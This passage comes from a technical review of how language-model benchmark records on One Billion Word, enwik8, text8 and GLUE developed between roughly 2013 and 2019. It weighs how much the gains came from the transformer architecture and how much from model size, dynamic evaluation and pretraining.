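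Each doubling of the LSTM layers lowered the loss by 0.09 nats on average. The first two doublings of the Mesh-TensorFlow transformer's layers lowered it by 0.10 and 0.09. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports an even larger effect in a byte-level recurrent model, where doubling the width of four layers lowered word perplexity by 22.5 points.

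The content of the test text may help explain why size mattered so much. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, argue that the benchmark favors models that write in the style of news articles and hold increasingly outdated knowledge of the world. A larger model has more room for the names and events of that period. (GPT-2, which trained on web pages, later did badly on this benchmark.)

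By late 2018, however, adding parameters alone barely helped. The last doubling of the Mesh-TensorFlow model improved perplexity only from 24.1 to 24.0, and Transformer-XL then beat it with a sixth of the parameters. Shazeer and colleagues had also seen diminishing returns above a billion parameters in their expert layer. But when they trained similar models on about 100 billion words of news, perplexity kept improving up to 68 billion parameters, so the limit depended on the amount of text as well as the size of the model.

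Architecture also mattered at equal size. Judging from its reported dimensions, Mesh-TensorFlow's second-smallest transformer has about 151 million parameters outside the word tables, the same as the big LSTM. After ten passes through the training data, the transformer reached a perplexity of 31.7 on validation data, 0.09 nats better than the LSTM's 34.7 on the test set. The mixture of experts beat the same LSTM by 0.21 nats with similar computation per word. At this scale, adding sparse experts to an LSTM appears to have helped more than replacing the LSTM with self-attention.

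With longer training, the transformer's advantage looks larger. Baevski and Auli's smallest model in the main comparison has about 200 million parameters outside its word tables and reached a perplexity of 25.2, which is 0.17 nats better than the best single LSTM of 2016. Some of that gain probably came from training methods, since the LSTM used a fixed base learning rate while the transformer's rose and fell on a schedule. Even the full gain is only about half of what Transformer-XL gained over the equally large QRNN on WikiText-103.

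Capacity explains much of the improvement up to 2018, but context handling also mattered. Dai and colleagues trained a Transformer-XL with about 0.3 billion parameters with and without its stored vectors from the previous segment. Perplexity was 25.2 with them and 27.1 without, a difference of 0.07 nats, nearly as large as in their WikiText-103 experiment. Text from earlier sentences should not have helped, because neighboring sentences in this benchmark are unrelated. Dai and colleagues attribute the gain to sentences that fixed-length segments cut in two, where the model without stored vectors had to predict the second half without seeing the first. The LSTMs of 2016 did not have this problem because they carried their running summary from one segment to the next.

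## Character prediction on enwik8 and text8

In enwik8 and text8, models predict characters instead of words. The first transformer to set a record on these benchmarks beat LSTMs with fixed weights by a large margin and LSTMs with dynamic evaluation by a small one. Both benchmarks keep their text in its original order, unlike One Billion Word.

### Two versions of Wikipedia

enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, including link markup and some text in non-Latin scripts. It contains 205 distinct byte values. Many non-English characters take more than one byte, so "bits per character" on enwik8 strictly means bits per byte. text8 comes from the same source without the markup, footnotes and punctuation. It spells out digits, so "20" becomes "two zero", which leaves 27 symbols. On both, researchers usually train on the first 90 million characters and divide the rest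 equally between validation and test.

A character-level model takes more steps than a word-level model to cover the same text. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) report in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* that a word and the space after it take up 5.1 bytes on average in the WikiText-2 test set, so a subject 20 words before its verb is about 100 steps away. They trained their recurrent models on segments of 200 to 250 characters, or about 40 to 50 words. The models carried a running summary of the text from one segment to the next, but the training signal stopped at the boundary, so they had no direct way to learn what to remember for longer.

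The enwik8 and text8 alphabets have at most 205 symbols, so the input and output tables are tiny. Unlike on WikiText-103, differences between models therefore come almost entirely from their layers and training.

enwik8 is also the file used in the Hutter Prize, a compression contest launched in 2006. A program that gives the next byte a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. cmix v13, a strong compression program from 2017, scores 1.23 bits per character, level with the best fixed-weight LSTM of early 2018. The comparison is loose, since a compressor starts from nothing and learns as it works through the file, while the LSTM has already trained on 90 million bytes.

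### The series from 2013 to 2019

The table gives test scores in bits per character for single models. Each model is dated by its first posting, except the multiplicative LSTM. Parameter counts are for enwik8.

| Date | System | Parameters (millions) | enwik8, fixed weights | enwik8, dynamic evaluation | text8, fixed weights | text8, dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2013 | Stacked LSTM, 7 layers | 21 | 1.67 | 1.33 | – | – |
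| March 2016 | LSTM with batch normalization | – | – | – | 1.36 | – |
| July 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 46 | 1.27 | – | 1.27 | – |
| May 2017 | Fast-slow LSTM | 47 | 1.25 | – | – | – |
| Sept. 2017 | Multiplicative LSTM | 46 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| March 2018 | LSTM, 3 layers | 47 | 1.23 | – | – | – |
| Aug. 2018 | Transformer, 12 layers | 44 | 1.11 | – | 1.18 | – |
| Aug. 2018 | Transformer, 64 layers | 235 | 1.06 | – | 1.13 | – |
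| Jan. 2019 | Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 277 | 0.99 | 0.94 (April) | 1.08 | 1.04 (April) |
| May 2019 | Adaptive-span transformer | 209 | 0.98 | – | 1.07 | – |
| Nov. 2019 | Compressive Transformer | 277 | 0.97 | – | – | – |

The multiplicative LSTM lets each character change how the network updates its summary. Before the usual LSTM step, it computes

m_t = (W_x x_t) ⊙ (W_h h_{t−1})

where x_t is the new character, h_{t−1} is the previous summary, W_x and W_h are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The LSTM then uses m_t in place of h_{t−1}. This helped most after surprises. On the character following an unexpected one, an early version had a loss of 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for a stacked LSTM, while the overall gap was 1.42 to 1.53.

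Krause and colleagues introduced the architecture in September 2016, but their initial experiments scored 1.42. The score of 1.24 appears in a later revision, which cites work from September 2017. The improvement came mostly from variational dropout and a larger model. A leaderboard that dates the 1.24 to 2016 would make recurrent models look as if they had barely improved in the two years before the transformer.

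### A jump over two different baselines

The 64-layer transformer beat the best fixed-weight recurrent models by 0.17 bits per character on enwik8 and 0.14 on text8. If words in enwik8 are about as long as those in WikiText-2, the enwik8 improvement is roughly 0.6 nats per word, more than the 0.43 nats on WikiText-103.

The transformer led by only 0.02 bits on enwik8 and 0.06 on text8 over the multiplicative LSTM with dynamic evaluation, which Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues had tested 11 months earlier in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). Dynamic evaluation, which updates the weights during the test, had improved the LSTM's enwik8 score by 0.16 bits, nearly as much as the transformer's lead over fixed-weight LSTMs. Even a version that updated only 250,000 parameters, about 0.5% of the total, reached 1.13 bits.

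AI Impacts' method gives very different answers for enwik8, depending on the earlier records:

| Records counted | Earlier trend | Bits per year | Transformer's gain | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, from 2013 | 1.67 (Aug. 2013) to 1.23 (March 2018) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.4 years |
| Fixed weights, from 2016 | 1.27 (July 2016) to 1.23 (March 2018) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 7 years |
| With dynamic evaluation | 1.33 (Aug. 2013) to 1.08 (Sept. 2017) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 7 months behind |

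The seven-year figure is fragile because it comes from dividing by a pace of barely 0.02 bits a year, and the highway network's 1.27 may come from a later revision. The comparison in the bottom row is uneven because only the LSTM adapts to the test text. For models with fixed weights, the 1.4-year lead is the most defensible of the three estimates, though the fast early progress used to calculate it partly reflects a weak start in 2013.

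Some of the jump also came from size. The 12-layer transformer had slightly fewer parameters than the best LSTMs and beat them by 0.12 bits on enwik8 and 0.09 on text8, about two-thirds of the larger transformer's lead. With dynamic evaluation, the multiplicative LSTM beat the 12-layer transformer on enwik8 and trailed it by only 0.01 bits on text8.

### Training 64 layers

The 12- and 64-layer transformers come from *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, by Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues at Google. In their first experiments, transformers with more than ten layers trained slowly and predicted poorly. The team solved this by adding auxiliary losses, which are extra prediction tasks used only during training.

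One of these tasks was to predict the next character at every position in a 512-character segment, instead of only at the end. Another was to predict the next character from every layer's output, which gave lower layers a direct training signal instead of one passed back through dozens of layers. In a network of n layers, the loss from intermediate layer l was dropped after a fraction l/(2n) of the training run, so only the top layer's loss remained in the second half. The third task was to also predict the character two steps ahead at each position, with the loss for that prediction given half weight.

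Al-Rfou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the effect on text8's validation set:

| Version of the 64-layer transformer | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.062 |
| No prediction two steps ahead | 1.068 |
| Original transformer's position signal | 1.069 |
| No losses at intermediate layers | 1.158 |
| Loss only at the last position | 2.482 |

The large difference in the bottom row comes from no longer making predictions at every position, a technique recurrent models already used. Without it, the model has far fewer predictions to learn from in the same number of updates.

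The losses at intermediate layers are better evidence that deep transformers needed new training methods. Removing them worsened the score by 0.096 bits. The complete model scored 1.13 on the test set, so a similar increase would have brought it to about 1.23. That would still have beaten the fixed-weight LSTMs, but not the dynamically evaluated LSTM or the 12-layer transformer. Al-Rfou and colleagues did not retune the reduced models, so the true effect may be smaller.

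Five months later, Dai and colleagues trained a 24-layer Transformer-XL without needing any such auxiliary losses. Their 12-layer version matched the 64-layer model's 1.06 on enwik8 with 17% of the parameters.

Training the 64-layer model to its best score took 175 hours on one of Google's TPU v2 devices. By then it had processed about 20 billion characters, or 228 passes through the training text. The model had more than twice as many parameters as the training text had characters, and it needed very heavy dropout.

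When Al-Rfou and colleagues gave the transformer only the previous 64 characters of text8, about 12 words, it scored 1.26, slightly better than the best fixed-weight recurrent models, which could carry information from much further back. The score improved to 1.20 with 128 characters and 1.13 with 512, but 1,024 brought no further gain. Longer context was therefore only part of the transformer's advantage. The model also predicted better from the last few words, perhaps because it was five times as large.

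### Longer memories in 2019

After the 64-layer model, most new records came from transformers that could use more text. Transformer-XL attended to 3,800 characters at test time, or roughly 740 words. The adaptive-span transformer learned how far back each attention head should reach, which saved memory in the lower layers, where most heads need only nearby text. The Compressive Transformer merged every three of its older stored vectors into one, which it kept in a second memory. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) used 3,072 of these compressed entries at test time, covering about 9,200 characters.

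These longer memories brought small gains. The enwik8 record improved by about 0.02 bits from Transformer-XL in January 2019 to the Compressive Transformer in November, close to the pace of fixed-weight recurrent models between 2016 and early 2018. The record seems to have fallen by about 0.24 bits in two steps, with the 64-layer model and then Transformer-XL, before slow progress resumed.

Efficiency improved more than the record scores did. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) matched the adaptive-span model's 0.98 on enwik8 with 114 million parameters instead of 209 million. *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019) changed only the order of the layers' components and matched the Compressive Transformer on enwik8 with 209 million parameters instead of 277 million. On text8, the same change made no difference beyond random variation.

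### Dynamic evaluation on both sides

*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) applied dynamic evaluation to the large Transformer-XL. This lowered the model's score by 0.05 bits on each benchmark, whereas the multiplicative LSTM had improved by 0.16 on enwik8 and 0.08 on text8. The paper concluded that transformers already capture more of the recurring patterns in a text, though not all. When both models use dynamic evaluation, Transformer-XL's enwik8 lead over the multiplicative LSTM falls from 0.25 bits to 0.14, and Transformer-XL has six times as many parameters.

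*Mogrifier LSTM* allows a comparison on enwik8 at similar sizes:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Fixed weights | Dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM | 46 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Retuned LSTM | 48 | 1.195 | 1.051 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 48 | 1.146 | 1.012 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Transformer-XL leads the Mogrifier by 0.09 bits with fixed weights, but the two are level with dynamic evaluation. "Mogrifier LSTM" warns that the comparison is not a fair test, because Transformer-XL was not run for the paper and its dynamic evaluation score came privately from Krause. A transformer tuned in the same framework might have kept a small lead.

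The retuned LSTM is an ordinary LSTM, yet it beats every fixed-weight recurrent score from before the transformer. Melis and colleagues' LSTM scored 1.30 bits per character in 2017, when memory limits kept its training segments to 50 characters, about ten words. The 2019 version, with 96 million parameters and 500-character segments, reached 1.155. Against this larger, better-trained LSTM, the 64-layer transformer's lead on enwik8 would have been under 0.10 bits instead of 0.17, a reduction of nearly half.

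### An LSTM with one attention head

Stephen Merity, who had led the work on AWD-LSTM, argued that researchers had abandoned recurrent models too early. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) imagines a history in which nobody published the transformer and asks how far LSTMs might have gone with the same effort from researchers and engineers. He built a four-layer LSTM with one attention head, near the top, that could look back over 5,000 characters. He trained it on enwik8 with almost no tuning, using a single desktop GPU, a Titan V.

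| Version | Parameters (millions) | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 51 | 1.312 | 1.330 |
| One attention head | 52 | 1.100 | 1.076 |
| One head in each of four layers | 54 | 1.096 | 1.068 |

The version with one head trained for 25 passes of 30 minutes each, or 12.5 hours in total. It had less than a quarter of the 64-layer transformer's parameters and scored within 0.02 bits of it. If it had appeared two years earlier, it would have narrowly beaten even the dynamically evaluated LSTM. *SHAQ* (2021) later replaced the LSTM layers with quasi-recurrent ones and reported better speed and accuracy.

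The result supports Merity's claim that recurrent models were under-explored, but much of his model's performance comes from attention. Without it, the model is far worse than other LSTMs of the same size. The 0.25-bit gap between his versions with and without attention overstates attention's contribution, because he reused the settings from the four-head model without retuning them. His model with attention beats the retuned LSTM of similar size by 0.12 bits, which is still a large gap.

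Merity's attention layer is much simpler than a transformer's. It stores each past vector once and does little computation on it afterwards. This is much like the continuous cache of 2016, so researchers could have tried something similar before the transformer. Other parts of the design, including a wide feed-forward layer, are closer to the transformer. The model also trailed the best small transformers of its time. A 39-million-parameter adaptive-span transformer scored 1.02, and Merity praised it for training on a single GPU in hours.

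The validation scores suggest that long memory helps more than usual on the enwik8 test text. Merity's models with attention score better on the test set than on validation, while the one without attention scores worse. The retuned LSTM also does worse on the test set with fixed weights (1.195, against 1.182 on validation), but better with dynamic evaluation (1.051, against 1.073). The test set, which is the last five million bytes, probably contains more repetition that models with long memory can use, which would slightly inflate the transformer's lead over fixed-weight LSTMs.

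An LSTM with dynamic evaluation, an LSTM with one attention head and a 64-layer transformer all scored between 1.05 and 1.08 bits per character on enwik8. Recurrence itself therefore probably hurt scores less than the lack of a good way to use distant text.

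## GLUE scores and the separation of architecture from pretraining

GLUE appeared in April 2018, ten months after the transformer paper, and by July 2019 the best systems had passed its human baseline. Those systems were all transformers, but researchers had also pretrained them on large amounts of unlabeled text, so the scores alone cannot show which change mattered. Several experiments from 2018 varied either the architecture or the pretraining and held the other fixed. They suggest that most of the gain depended on pretraining, and that the transformer helped mainly in pretrained models.

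### From the first baselines to the human score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, most of which were already popular. In MultiNLI and RTE, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in WNLI what a pronoun refers to. MRPC, QQP and STS-B test whether it can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. In SST-2, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The overall score weights the tasks equally, so RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MultiNLI, with 393,000.

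| Date | System | Architecture | GLUE test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Baseline with pretrained word vectors only | LSTM | 63.9 |
| April 2018 | Baseline with ELMo features and attention | LSTM | 70.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT | Transformer | 72.8 |
| Oct. 2018 | BERT-Large | Transformer | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | BigBird | Transformer | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | Human baseline | – | 87.1 |
| June and July 2019 | XLNet and RoBERTa (ensembles) | Transformer | Above 87.1 |

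GPT's gain depends on which version of the baseline is used. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues compare GPT with an earlier best of 68.9, a gain of 3.9 points. Their introduction gives the gain as 5.5, which does not match their results table. Wang, Singh and colleagues later revised the baseline to 70.0, reducing the gain to 2.8. BERT, a transformer like GPT, scored 7.7 points higher than GPT, a much larger gain than GPT's over either baseline.

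Nangia and Bowman estimated the human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers. BigBird, a version of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together, scored 3.2 points below that baseline.

That whole deficit came from WNLI, the smallest task, with 634 training examples. No system had beaten the 65.1% accuracy of always giving the most common answer, while the crowdworkers scored 95.9%, a difference of 3.4 points on the nine-task average. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and the crowdworkers 85.9. BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set on which BERT-Large scored 1.6 points higher than on the original, and after adjusting for this, BigBird and the crowdworkers are about level. So the date on which a system passed the human baseline depended heavily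 on when someone found a way to improve on WNLI.

The baseline is also low in places. BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points on one of the two QQP measures, after training on 364,000 labeled pairs. On the examples where all five workers agreed, the human score was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder suite that replaced GLUE, has the same problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that a Microsoft system had already passed SuperGLUE's human baseline, by 90.3 to 89.8, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable.

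### Three tasks with a longer history

GLUE has no scores from before the transformer paper, so nobody can fit an earlier trend to it. Some of its component tasks are older. SST-2 uses data from 2013, and MultiNLI succeeded SNLI, a 2015 dataset with the same format. The table gives test accuracy and includes ensembles in the column for earlier records.

| Task | Record before GPT | GPT | BERT-Large |
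|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| SNLI | 89.3 | 89.9 | – |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |

"Matched" means that the test sentences come from the same kinds of text as the training sentences.

On SST-2, GPT scored lower than a multiplicative LSTM from 2017 that was also pretrained as a language model. On SNLI, GPT beat the previous record by 0.6 points. Neither result looks like a break in the trend with the arrival of the first pretrained transformer.

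On MultiNLI, by contrast, the two best ensembles before GPT scored 80.2 around the start of 2018 and 80.6 in April, a pace of about 1.3 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, that puts GPT about one year ahead of trend and BERT about four. These leads are very uncertain because the trend rests on only two ensembles, posted less than four months apart. The raw gains are more informative. BERT beat GPT by 4.6 points, three times GPT's gain over the earlier record, without a change of architecture.

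### What changed from ELMo to BERT

ELMo, from early 2018, is a pair of LSTM language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. To represent word k, it combines the vectors h_{k,j} that the LSTMs compute at each layer j:

ELMo_k = γ Σ_j s_j h_{k,j}

The LSTMs give the word "bank" a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans, but they stay frozen during training on the task. A separate model for the task learns the weights s_j and the scale γ.

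Radford and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, a single left-to-right transformer, by continuing to train all of its parameters on the labeled examples. For tasks with two sentences, they joined the sentences into one sequence with a separator between them. Self-attention could then compare words across the two sentences, so these tasks needed no special network.

Andrew Dai and Quoc Le fine-tuned whole LSTM language models in 2015, before the transformer existed. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder introduced ULMFiT, which pretrained an AWD-LSTM on WikiText-103 and fine-tuned it to classify text. ULMFiT shared much of GPT's method but used a recurrent network, and it did not address the sentence-pair tasks that make up most of GLUE.

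BERT uses context from both sides of a word in every layer. An ordinary language model cannot do this, because after the first layer, information about each word would leak into the prediction of that word through its neighbors and make the prediction trivial. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. They did not mask every chosen token because the mask symbol never appears in the downstream tasks. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

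| | ELMo | GPT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Two LSTMs, 2 layers each | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 24 layers |
| Predicts | Next word, separately in each direction | Next token | Masked tokens; whether passages are adjacent | Same as BERT-Base |
| Pretraining text | 0.8 billion words of shuffled news sentences | 0.8 billion words of books | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Same as BERT-Base |
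| Parameters (millions) | 94, without the output layer | About 110 | 110 | 340 |
| Use | Frozen features | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned |

GPT differed from ELMo in architecture, pretraining text and method of use. BERT-Base had almost the same architecture and size as GPT, but a different pretraining objective and four times as much pretraining text. BERT also processed four times as many words in each of its million updates.

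### GPT with an LSTM, and GPT without pretraining

Radford and colleagues tested the effects of architecture and pretraining within one framework. They replaced the transformer with an LSTM while keeping the pretraining and fine-tuning, and separately trained the transformer on only the labeled tasks. The average score covers eight tasks and excludes WNLI.

| Version | Average | CoLA | SST-2 | STS-B | MultiNLI | QNLI |
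|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74.7 | 45.4 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 90.5 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 84.0 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 71.2 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, while replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. One task, STS-B, exaggerates the difference. It has only 7,000 training examples, and without pretraining the transformer barely learned it, scoring 51 points lower. Excluding STS-B, the drops are 9.5 and 4.8 points, so pretraining still matters about twice as much as the transformer.

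The order reverses on MultiNLI, where the LSTM version lost 8.1 points and the version without pretraining lost 6.1. With 393,000 labeled examples, a transformer can learn much of the task from scratch. Someone who thinks the architecture was the main advance could reasonably cite this result.

But the LSTM in this test was weak. It had one layer of 2,048 units, against the transformer's 12 layers, and it had to carry the first sentence of a pair in its running summary while reading the second. LSTM systems for MultiNLI normally used attention to compare the two sentences directly. In August 2018, one such system with ELMo-style features scored 80.1 on the MultiNLI test set, 2.0 points below GPT's 82.1. As in translation, a recurrent network did much better with attention. Most of the 8.1-point difference therefore probably comes from the simplicity of Radford and colleagues' LSTM.

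### One corpus, three architectures

The 80.1 comes from *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), the most direct comparison of architectures under pretraining in this period. Peters, Neumann and colleagues pretrained LSTMs, a transformer and a gated convolutional network on One Billion Word. They then used each, like ELMo, as a source of frozen features for existing task models. Their baseline was GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that do not change with context.

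The table gives test scores on four tasks, of which only MultiNLI is part of GLUE. The others are semantic role labeling (working out who did what to whom), parsing, and finding names. The parameter counts cover only the layers that process context.

| Features | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI | Role labeling | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
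| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolutions, 16 layers | 67 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

The transformer's features beat GloVe by 1.2 to 2.7 points but trailed the two-layer LSTM's by 0.2 to 0.6. In this setting, using a pretrained language model made several times as much difference as the choice of architecture.

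Several aspects of the experiment made it hard for the transformer to do better. The transformer had half as many parameters as the smaller LSTM. One Billion Word consists of shuffled sentences, so direct access to distant words helped little in pretraining. The task models on top were largely LSTMs, which could make up for some of what a pretrained network lacked. Because the pretrained features stayed frozen, the comparison cannot show whether transformers adapt better when fine-tuned, but it does show that pretraining worked well without self-attention.

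The transformer computed its features three to five times as fast as the two-layer LSTM, although Peters and colleagues had not optimized the LSTM's code. They noted that the faster architectures could be trained on much larger corpora.

### One encoder, many kinds of pretraining

The opposite experiment keeps the architecture fixed. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, pretrained the same two-layer bidirectional LSTM on a range of tasks, froze it, and trained a small model for each GLUE task on top. These are averages on the development sets:

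| Pretraining of the LSTM | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.2 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 66.9 |
| English–German translation | 68.1 |
| MultiNLI | 69.1 |
| Language modeling, WikiText-103 | 70.1 |
| Language modeling, One Billion Word | 70.4 |

Language modeling was the best single pretraining task, but it raised the average GLUE score only 2.2 points above that of an LSTM with random weights. About 70% of that gain came from CoLA, where the score rose from 16.9 to 30.7, while scores on the two inference tasks with the most training data barely changed. Rerunning the random encoder with different seeds changed its average by about 0.4, so many of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

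This result seems to conflict with the 14.8 points that GPT lost without pretraining. Part of the explanation is that the random encoder received words through a pretrained component of ELMo, and the task models could use those word vectors directly. The LSTM was also frozen and fairly small. In the same study, the full ELMo reached 71.2 and BERT-Base 78.8. Pretraining a modest LSTM and freezing it evidently helped much less than what Devlin and colleagues did with BERT, so "pretraining" is too broad a label for the difference.

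Freezing the pretrained model does not seem to explain much of the difference. Devlin and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT-Base with a frozen one that fed features to a small LSTM on a named-entity recognition task. The fine-tuned model scored 96.4 on the development set, the frozen one 96.1 and ELMo 95.7. A result from one task is not conclusive for GLUE, but it makes the pretraining objective, the amount of text and the size of the model more likely explanations.

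### What BERT added to GPT

Devlin and colleagues removed BERT-Base's two new training objectives in turn, keeping the pretraining text and settings the same. The scores are accuracies on development sets.

| Version of BERT-Base | MultiNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| No adjacent-passage task | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Also left-to-right instead of masked | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 |
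| Also an untrained LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 |

Switching from masked to left-to-right prediction lowered the average score on these four tasks by 3.0 points. Three-quarters of that drop came from MRPC, which has fewer than 4,000 training examples. Scores on the other three tasks fell by an average of 1.0 point.

For the last row, Devlin and colleagues kept the left-to-right transformer and added a bidirectional LSTM on top of it during fine-tuning, so the row does not compare the LSTM with the transformer. They wanted to see whether the LSTM could supply the right-hand context that a left-to-right model lacks. It did not help on GLUE, but it recovered 7 of the 10 points lost on a question-answering task in which the model has to mark the answer in a passage.

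The left-to-right version is close to a GPT trained on four times as much text. It scored 82.1 on MultiNLI, the same as GPT's test score, so the extra text and training seem to have done little for a left-to-right model on that task. The objective explains more of the difference. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) supports this with a separate transformer that predicts each word from the text on both sides. That model made large gains over GPT on every GLUE task reported in the paper, and predicting the middle word worked better than predicting leftward and rightward separately. More text did help that model, though, up to 18 billion tokens.

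BERT's scores also rose with model size. With three layers, it scored 77.9 on MultiNLI's development set, below the best LSTM systems. It reached 84.4 with 12 layers and 86.6 with 24 layers and a wider network. The MRPC score rose from 79.8 to 87.8 over the same range, even though MRPC has few labeled examples. Devlin and colleagues thought this was the first convincing evidence that very large models help on very small tasks if the models have had enough pretraining.

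Pretraining objectives continued to improve after BERT. Trained on the same text as BERT-Large, *XLNet* (2019) averaged 1.7 points higher on eight GLUE development sets than the best of three BERT variants. More than half of that gain came from one task, RTE. XLNet also borrowed parts of Transformer-XL, so its objective may not account for the whole gain.

A test that Nangia and Bowman ran on BERT-Large may best illustrate what pretraining changed. When they fine-tuned the model on no more than 1,000 examples per task, it scored 70.7 on GLUE. The best ELMo baseline of April 2018 had scored 70.0 with the full training sets.

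### A rough split of the gain

These results allow a rough breakdown of the rise in scores from a plain LSTM to BERT-Large. The averages below cover the same eight tasks as Radford and colleagues' experiment and use the same measures where possible. The starting point is the GLUE baseline without a pretrained language model.

| Step | Average after it | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors only | 63.4 | – | – |
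| Pretrain an LSTM as a language model and fine-tune it | 69.1 | 5.7 | 31% |
| Replace the LSTM with a transformer (GPT) | 74.7 | 5.6 | 31% |
| Add BERT's objectives, text and longer training, at the same size | 79.1 | 4.4 | 24% |
| Enlarge the model (BERT-Large) | 81.6 | 2.5 | 14% |

On this accounting, changing the architecture contributed a little under a third of the 18-point gain. But the size of each contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made. A transformer without pretraining scored 59.9, 3.5 points below the plain LSTM. If the architecture changes first, its contribution is therefore negative, and pretraining contributes 14.8 points, or 81% of the total. Averaging the two orders gives the architecture about 1 point and pretraining about 10.

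The split also assumes that the plain LSTM is a fair stand-in for GPT's missing fourth version, an LSTM without pretraining. The plain LSTM's word vectors came from a huge web corpus, which gave it some advantage over the transformer that scored 59.9, and its training setup was different. GLUE's organizers revised QNLI, so scores on that task may not all come from the same test set. These problems could shift the figures by a few points, but they probably do not explain the whole pattern, in which the transformer helps a pretrained model but does not help, or even harms, a model trained only on the labeled examples.

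The table also favors pretraining by counting BERT's extra text and size separately from architecture, although the transformer may have made both practical. Training BERT-Large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and an LSTM with the same 340 million parameters would have had to process the text one token at a time. If an LSTM could not have been scaled up in the same way, the transformer deserves some of the credit for the table's last two steps. None of the GLUE experiments tested this, because none trained an LSTM at that scale.

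The most defensible reading is that GLUE's large jump in October 2018 required pretraining and that a transformer made it easier to achieve. The jump is poor evidence for a break at the transformer's arrival. GPT, the first transformer on GLUE, improved on the LSTM baseline by 2.8 points. Its lead shrinks to 1.1 points when Devlin and colleagues compare it with the best earlier result on each task, from any system. Those earlier results average 74.0, while GPT averages 75.1 on the same measure, BERT-Base 79.6 and BERT-Large 82.1.

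### Pretraining without attention

Later researchers revisited the question with better alternatives to the transformer. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021) compared pretrained convolutional networks with pretrained transformers on seven tasks, and the convolutional networks did better on six. Pretraining helped both in much the same way, but it changed how the architectures ranked, so results without pretraining are a poor guide to which will do best with it. The seven tasks are a different set from GLUE's nine. Convolutions have no direct way to compare distant words, which could hurt them more on tasks with two sentences.

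*Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that matched BERT's average GLUE score without using attention. Its state-space layers pass information along a sequence through a running state, as a recurrent network does, but the update is linear, so all positions can be computed in parallel during training. The layers never compare pairs of words. Gates that multiply vectors together provide some of the flexibility that attention would provide.

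This is good evidence that a model can reach BERT's level without self-attention. It is weaker evidence about 2018, because state-space layers of this kind did not yet exist and their designers had four more years of experience. The layers also kept parallel training, the transformer's most practical advantage over the LSTM.

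## GPT-2's scores on the older language-modeling benchmarks

In February 2019, OpenAI tested GPT-2, a large pretrained transformer, on the older language-modeling benchmarks without training it on any of their text. It set new records on nearly all of them. These scores are hard to place on the earlier trend lines because GPT-2 was trained on different text and was much larger than most of the models it beat.

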